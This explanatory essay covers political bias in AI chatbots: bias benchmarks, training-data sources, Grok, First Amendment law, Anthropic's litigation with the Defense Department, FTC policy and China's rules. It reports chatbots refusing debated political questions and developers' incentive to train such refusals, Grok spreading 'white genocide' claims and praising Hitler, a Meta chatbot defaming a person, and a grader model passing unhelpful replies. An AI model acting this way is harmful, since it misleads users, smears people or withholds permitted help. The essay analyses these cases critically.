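A chatbot may show a political slant under pressure that is not apparent in its short answers. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios, such as a friend defending a city's decision to become a sanctuary for immigrants, and pushed them towards a decision over four stages. AI judges scored the values in each reply from −100 for fully conservative to +100 for fully liberal. Seven models averaged between 25 and 39. Grok averaged −8, which was not statistically different from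 zero.

However, when Khetan and Khetan gave the judges a deliberately balanced answer, it scored 15.5 on average, so the true centre was about 15.5 rather than zero. Measured from that point, Claude's score of 25 is a lean of only about 9 points, while Grok is about 23 points to the right.

European results are more mixed. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models with politicians' recorded votes and found left-leaning or centrist tendencies, and a clear bias against right-wing conservative parties. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), from Chalmers University of Technology, describes a study in which researchers had six models write roughly 148,000 texts on 107 issues before Sweden's 2026 election. They found no consistent support for any party, and most models usually ended up near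 the middle of Swedish politics. Part of the difference may be that Sweden's political centre is to the left of America's on subjects such as public healthcare, so the same answer could look moderate in Sweden and liberal in the United States.

### Where the lean comes from

When it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, Meta blamed the lean on the text available on the internet. Counts of documents in open training datasets give this explanation some support. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that only about 5% of the documents used for the first stage of training were political, but that left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about three to one across the datasets it examined. The imbalance was greater in post-training data. In one such dataset, 2.27% of documents leaned left and 0.36% leaned right, a ratio of more than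 six to one.

The counts don't prove that the documents caused the lean, and the large companies don't publish their own training data. But comparisons of models before and after post-training suggest that this stage generally makes them more liberal. It's unclear how much of that shift comes from the politics of the people who rate sample answers and how much from rules about harm and respect that happen to match liberal positions.

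The distinction matters because Executive Order 14319 bans only intentional slant. It is unclear whether the ban would cover a developer that knew about an inherited lean and left it in place.

Post-training can also reduce slant. Phan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on about 500 prompts for consistent tone and another 500 for helpfulness. Its average score on their test rose from 36% to 78%, higher than any leading model they tested. Some improvement was to be expected because the training and the test both relied on their own idea of bias, but the model also improved on other tests.

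### The approaches of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have each published results from their own tests of political bias, with Anthropic's appearing in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). The companies have similar aims but measure different things.

| Developer | Stated aim | Test material | Grader | Main result for its own models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Objective by default, with the user in control | About 500 questions on 100 topics, each topic in five political tones | GPT-5 | GPT-5 about 30% less biased than earlier models |
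| Anthropic | Equal depth, engagement and quality for opposing views | 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 95% even-handed, Sonnet 4.5 94% |
| Meta | Explain both sides without favouring some views | A set of debated topics | Not stated | Llama 4 shows a strong lean half as often as Llama 3.3 |

OpenAI looks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. On its scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138. Emotionally charged questions from the left reduced the models' objectivity more than charged questions from the right did.

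OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. That total includes answers about recipes, homework and computer code, so the figure is a poor guide to the risk of bias for someone who asks about abortion. The test also left out answers that rely on web search, which many people would use for election news.

OpenAI judged answers against its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. That standard has also changed since then. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Faithfulness to human intent is now the foundation, and the document leaves more to the model's judgment where instructions don't cover a situation. The 2025 scores therefore don't measure how well newer models meet the revised standard.

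Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained Claude to show certain character traits, one of which is to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. Anthropic also ran its paired-prompt test on rival models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness and Grok 4 scored 96%, both slightly ahead of Claude, while GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. Claude ran with a system prompt that asks for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. That may have lowered GPT-5's score, although Gemini still scored highest.

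The test counts two equally good essays arguing opposite sides as even-handed, so a high score doesn't mean that a model usually gives both sides in a single answer. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views more often than any other model in the test, but in only 46% of its answers.

The companies' results conflict most over Llama 4. Meta reported that the model refused fewer than 2% of requests on debated topics and showed a strong lean about as often as Grok. In Anthropic's test, it refused 9% and scored 30 points below Grok for even-handedness. Both results could be right because the tests used different prompts. The two graders that Anthropic compared also disagreed most about Llama 4. One of them, GPT-5, sometimes passed replies that sounded helpful but didn't do what the user asked.

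Stray and colleagues complain that company tests are opaque, consider only the American left and right, and don't ask people what they think of the answers. The first complaint is less fair to Anthropic, which published its prompts and grading instructions so that others could rerun the test. But even an open test depends on what its author chooses to count. Four of the six models in Anthropic's test scored between 94% and 97% for balance, yet newer models from the same companies had inconsistent tone in Phan and colleagues' test, and human raters found that Claude and Gemini leaned liberal. In both the independent tests and OpenAI's, models handled charged questions worse than neutral ones.

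Meta's efforts also drew suspicion from experts, who told Axios that the company seemed more interested in pleasing critics of "woke" AI than in neutrality (*Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows*, 2025). The same month, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta for defamation, alleging that its chatbot had repeatedly and falsely said he took part in the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, KION reported.

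Meta settled in August 2025. The agreement made Starbuck a consultant on political bias and false statements in the company's AI, according to Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*. In a joint statement, the two sides said Meta had made "tremendous strides" on both problems. Starbuck's complaint was serious, but it concerned a false accusation, and no court ruled on whether the chatbot was biased. Hiring one activist doesn't make a chatbot neutral unless someone checks that his advice improves its answers for people who disagree with him.

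### Grok and "truth-seeking"

Elon Musk, who controls xAI, has promoted Grok as an alternative to chatbots he considers too politically correct. Grok's declared aim is to seek the truth rather than to treat each side equally. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces Grok 4's system prompt, which allowed it to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer to a subjective political question and pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" instead. Anthropic generally wants Claude not to take a side where reasonable people disagree, while xAI gives Grok more freedom to do so.

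That avoids false balance on questions of fact, but it leaves xAI to decide what is true. In June 2025 Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in America had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk publicly called the answer false and said he was working on it. When an owner corrects a chatbot, users can't easily tell whether its answers become more accurate or just closer to his own views.

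Two other incidents that year showed how quickly a chatbot's politics can change. In May, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and began publishing its prompts. In July, days after Musk announced an improved version, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler on X, Musk's social network. xAI apologised and blamed an update that instructed Grok, among other things, not to be afraid to offend the politically correct. A yearly audit like the one in Senator Blackburn's draft could easily miss a change that lasts a day.

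Some independent studies place Grok with the left-leaning majority of models, while others find it the only right-leaning one, as *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* notes. Stray and colleagues found that it leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others. In *PoliticsBench*, its scores varied far more than most other models' did, so its average is a poor guide to any one answer.

Grok does seem more willing to take a side. When the Swedish researchers worded the issues neutrally, Grok's texts were mostly one-sided in favour of the proposal on 50 of the 107 issues, according to *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026). GPT's texts were mostly one-sided in favour on only two issues and mostly balanced on 77. Some of the proposals were left-wing and others right-wing, so this doesn't show that Grok is conservative. It does help explain how Grok could do so well in Anthropic's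 test, where each request already came from one side or the other.

Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, shows the clearest sign of a rightward shift. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compared its biographies of 1,022 American politicians with Wikipedia's. On average, Republicans' biographies were further to the right than on Wikipedia, while Democrats' showed no shift. Researchers could check this because every reader of an encyclopedia sees the same article, whereas most of Grok's conversations with users are private.

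## Whether the Constitution allows a balance rule

The First Amendment protects speech from government control, but courts have applied it differently to different media. The Supreme Court let the government require balance from broadcasters in 1969, then stopped Florida from requiring something similar from newspapers in 1974. Whether a balance rule for chatbots would be legal therefore depends partly on whether a chatbot developer is more like a broadcaster or a newspaper.

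### The argument from broadcasting

The argument for extending the fairness doctrine to chatbots assumes that a few firms control a channel the public depends on, that the public's interest in hearing several sides outweighs the owner's interest in choosing what to say, and that a duty of balance would widen debate. If all three are true, a balance rule would serve free speech. The law professor Jerome Barron made a similar case about newspapers in 1967, arguing that the public needed a right of access to the press.

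The Supreme Court accepted much of this reasoning for radio in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969). A Pennsylvania station had aired an attack by the preacher Billy James Hargis on Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a book criticizing Barry Goldwater. Cook asked for free time to reply, the station refused, and the FCC ordered it to provide the time. The justices unanimously upheld the order. They reasoned that far more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, so the government had to choose who could use them and could require those it chose to share them. They concluded that listeners' rights came before the station's in those conditions.

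Chatbots have no equivalent of broadcasting's limited set of frequencies. Nobody needs a federal licence to release a chatbot, and one company's chatbot doesn't stop another company from releasing its own.

Supporters could reply that market concentration has the same effect as scarcity. The Court faced that argument in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), in which Barron represented Pat Tornillo, a union leader running for the Florida legislature. After the *Herald* criticised Tornillo, he invoked a state law to demand space for a reply. Chief Justice Burger's opinion described at length how most cities had come to have one newspaper owner and how hard it was to start a rival. The Court still unanimously struck down the law. It reasoned that editors might avoid controversy to escape the cost of printing replies, and that even if replies cost nothing to print, the law would force editors to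 publish what they had chosen to leave out. Lawyers call this second harm compelled speech, meaning expression the government forces a private speaker to make or carry.

A better precedent for the concentration argument is *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC*, in which the Court narrowly upheld a law requiring cable companies to carry local television stations. A cable company controlled the only line into many homes and could cut off a station completely. But the law applied regardless of what the stations said, whereas enforcing a balance rule requires judging the content of answers. Chatbot users can also switch more easily than cable customers could. Westwood and his colleagues tested models from eight companies. If a few firms came to control access to information, competition law could address that without requiring officials to judge the political content of answers.

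### Whether a duty of balance chills speech

The third premise, that balance duties widen debate, is a question of fact, and the FCC came to believe that they narrow it. Its 1987 decision to stop enforcing the fairness doctrine arose from a complaint about a television station in Syracuse, New York, that had run advertisements in favour of a nuclear power plant. The FCC reasoned that a station owed airtime to the other side only after it had raised an issue, so the safest course was to raise fewer issues. Stations also had a duty to cover controversial issues, which should have prevented this, but the FCC had rarely enforced it.

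Much of the FCC's evidence came from broadcasters, who had an interest in ending the doctrine. In 1989, a federal appeals court upheld the FCC's decision but did not rule on whether the doctrine was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court has never overruled *Red Lion*.

The economists Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa looked for the chilling effect in what stations broadcast. Their 1997 study found that the share of AM stations with news, talk or other informational formats rose from about 7% in 1987 to about 28% in 1995. The timing fits the FCC's account, but AM stations were also losing music listeners to FM, and cheap satellite distribution made national talk shows possible. The figures therefore can't show how much of the growth came from repeal. They also measure the amount of talk rather than its variety, and much of the new talk radio was conservative.

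Chatbot developers could have a stronger incentive than radio stations to avoid controversy. A station has to fill its airtime, but a developer can train a model to decline political questions and lose only a little usefulness. Senator Blackburn's draft would allow this because it would not require chatbots to discuss politics. A rule that also penalised refusals would prevent it, but only by requiring developers to produce political speech.

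### Whether a chatbot's answers are its developer's speech

The compelled-speech objection became stronger with *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws restricting content moderation by large social media platforms, and the Texas law barred them from removing posts based on viewpoint. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, which hadn't considered the full range of services the laws covered. But Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform makes its own expressive choices when it compiles a feed under its own content rules, and that a state can't override those choices to get a better balance of views. Justice Alito and two colleagues regarded that part as non-binding.

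A direct balance rule is probably unconstitutional under *Moody* if a chatbot's answers are its developer's speech. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argues that they often are. In a letter to the FTC, it compared OpenAI's Model Spec with a platform's moderation rules, since both record a company's judgments about what its product should say and which sources deserve trust (ACLU, 2026). The comparison is reasonable, but a platform chooses among posts that people have written, whereas no one at OpenAI sees a ChatGPT answer before the user does. Justice Barrett raised a related doubt in *Moody* when she asked whether a person has made an expressive choice if a company hands moderation over to an AI tool.

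The best-known ruling on whether chatbot output is speech left the question open. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, declined to hold at that early stage that the output was speech, but she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

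Courts have since given more protection to people who make political material with AI. The ACLU cites two rulings, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) in California and *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026) in Hawaii, that treated AI-generated political speech as protected. Those cases don't settle the question for developers, because a satirist who publishes a fake video has chosen its message.

Even if developers have no speech rights in the answers, users may have a right to receive them. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered communist propaganda from abroad only to Americans who asked for it. The Court relied on the readers' rights, not those of foreign governments. A rule that kept people from getting a one-sided answer they wanted would face the same objection.

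A developer's First Amendment claim is strongest when the slant is deliberate, because a company that writes detailed rules for political answers has made something like an editorial choice. A company has made no such choice if its model absorbed a lean from the internet. This creates a problem for regulators because Executive Order 14319 and the FTC both target intentional slant, which developers have the strongest constitutional grounds to defend.

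The ACLU accepts that the government can regulate AI used for conduct, such as screening job applicants or tenants. On that view, Blackburn's audit for viewpoint discrimination would be at more risk in court than an audit for discrimination against Republican job applicants, which resembles ordinary civil rights law. Officials checking a chatbot's essays for viewpoint discrimination would be policing opinions.

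### Conditions in government contracts

The government has more freedom when it buys a chatbot than when it regulates one. An agency can ask for a model that doesn't give political opinions unless asked, just as it can tell a press officer to keep personal views out of a statement. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government stop federally funded family-planning clinics from recommending abortion, partly because their staff could still do so outside the funded programme.

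The rule against unconstitutional conditions limits that freedom. The government can't offer a benefit or contract on terms that improperly require someone to give up a constitutional right. In 2013 the Court ruled that the government couldn't make groups receiving money to fight HIV adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the requirement governed what they said outside the programme. The government also can't use contracts to punish critics, as the Court ruled in 1996 in the case of a Kansas rubbish collector who said his county had ended his contract because he criticised its officials.

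Under these cases, the Unbiased AI Principles are probably lawful as written. They apply only to models that agencies buy, and a company can build a separate version for the government. Anthropic, for example, has supplied national security agencies with "Claude Gov" models since March 2025. A smaller vendor might find it cheaper to give all its customers the federal version, but that commercial pressure alone probably doesn't make the condition unconstitutional.

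The greater danger is in how officials apply the terms. If an agency rejected a model suitable for federal use because the company's public chatbot had criticised the president, it would be using a contract to control speech outside that contract. The order names only DEI as a dogma, which would help a vendor argue that officials had targeted one viewpoint. A vague standard also makes it harder for a court to tell a real finding of bias from a pretext.

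### Anthropic v. Department of War

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested the limit on punishing contractors. The dispute was over military uses of Claude, and neither side's case depended on whether Claude's answers were politically balanced. President Trump did call Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" when he ordered agencies to stop using its technology.

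Judge Rita Lin set out the facts in the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Anthropic's terms barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two, saying Claude wasn't safe for either purpose. On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly explained the refusal. The next day Trump issued his order, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it, even on work unrelated to the military.

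On 27 August Lin ruled that these measures were unlawful retaliation. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for the measures. The evidence on motive was unusually direct. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and the department had complained in its risk memo of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic's restrictions had also been in force for two years, and in that time the department had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance.

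The government asked Lin to apply a more lenient test, which courts use when the government acts as an employer or customer. She declined because a ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic went far beyond the government's own purchases. She added that Anthropic would win even under the more lenient test. Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair process and that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the procurement statute.

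Her judgment doesn't give Anthropic a contract. *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) explains that the department may still refuse Anthropic's products or move to another supplier by lawful means. The judgment also didn't affect a second designation that Hegseth had made under a different law, which only the federal appeals court in Washington could review.

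The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because it supported AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute, which she thought covered only deliberate subversion.

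The two courts differ most over motive. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government in Washington, argued after Lin's ruling that a supplier can't reserve control over lawful military uses of a tool that missions depend on. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. His argument is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it doesn't explain why a defence contractor should have had to stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

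The Washington ruling could matter beyond this dispute because the majority decided that a company can be a supply chain risk without hostile intent. Under that reasoning, what a company does to its model matters regardless of its motive. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, warns that the law could become a way to coerce suppliers. An official might try to apply the same reasoning to political values trained into a model. However, the statute requires a finding that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available, which would be hard to justify for a slanted office chatbot.

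Neither case is clearly over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. In California, the government's appeal against a temporary order from March was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. To appeal the August judgment, the government had to file a separate notice within 60 days. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal, but it is unclear whether it filed the notice.

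### The dispute over the FTC's deception theory

The FTC's theory avoids some of these problems because it requires sellers to be honest about a product but doesn't require the product to be balanced. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising, and the government can require sellers to disclose plain facts about what they sell. Supporters can therefore argue that the theory requires only disclosure.

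Some opponents of the FTC's approach accept its aim. Bilal Sayyed of TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, says consumers deserve to know if a company designed an AI system to pursue goals other than the ones it told them about. But he objects that the FTC presumes a promise that no company made, without evidence that customers expect it.

His colleague Berin Szóka argues more broadly that nobody can objectively verify a promise of fairness, and that the FTC has therefore left alone such promises from encyclopedias and cable news channels. In 2004, for example, campaigners asked the FTC to act against Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced". The chairman, Timothy Muris, refused, saying that the agency couldn't judge the slogan without judging the news. To prove that a chatbot was less objective about immigration than its customers expected, the FTC would have to judge its answers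 in much the same way.

Letting companies comply by disclosing their aims doesn't fully resolve the constitutional objection. Szóka argues that making a company label itself as biased is compelled speech. The ACLU adds that courts have repeatedly rejected laws that forced companies to state their views on contested political topics, including a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderated such content. The FTC's test for an adequate disclosure is also open-ended, and a company that sincerely considers its chatbot neutral wouldn't know what to disclose.

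The theory works best for specific claims that someone can check. If a company advertised that it gave its chatbot no political instructions, but its system prompt told the chatbot to favour one party, the FTC could prove deception without deciding which party was right. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objects that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth, but that objection is much weaker in such a case than in one where the only evidence is that officials found the answers slanted.

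Critics also accuse the FTC of choosing its targets by viewpoint. Sayyed says the proposal applies its disclosure principle "to one set of viewpoints but not another". The FTC's general wording covers both political sides, but its warning about anti-discrimination training gives the accusation some support. The ACLU replies that discrimination in hiring or lending is illegal conduct, and that customers may reasonably expect AI tools to obey the law.

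How the FTC enforces its policy would be better evidence of viewpoint discrimination than the policy's wording. Viewpoint discrimination means that the government treats speech differently depending on the opinion expressed. An even-handed regulator would examine episodes such as Elon Musk's public promise to correct Grok after it gave an answer he disliked, along with any undisclosed effort to make a chatbot more progressive. Unequal enforcement would support a claim of viewpoint discrimination.

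### The comparison with China

Some critics compare the American measures with China's rules, which openly prescribe political content. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values". Providers must also prevent output that incites people to subvert state power, overthrow the socialist system or harm the country's image.

Chinese regulators check compliance before release. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Under a national standard that took effect in November 2025, the provider keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of prohibited questions, but no more than 5% of a second set, which includes questions about China's political system and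 history. A company therefore can't comply by making its chatbot avoid politics. When DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, users quickly found that it wouldn't discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre.

The comparison is fair in some respects. In both countries, officials have named ideas they don't want AI to promote. The GSA's first draft would also have let the government test models with benchmarks that contractors couldn't see. Developers who fear losing business may change their models before anyone orders them to.

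China's rules apply to private companies serving the public and require them to take a particular side. Executive Order 14319 covers only federal purchases and lets a chatbot argue any side a user requests. An American company can also sue the government and win, as Anthropic did in California. Blackburn's draft is closer to China's rules because it would bind private providers, but its audits would check for unequal treatment of viewpoints, which China requires.
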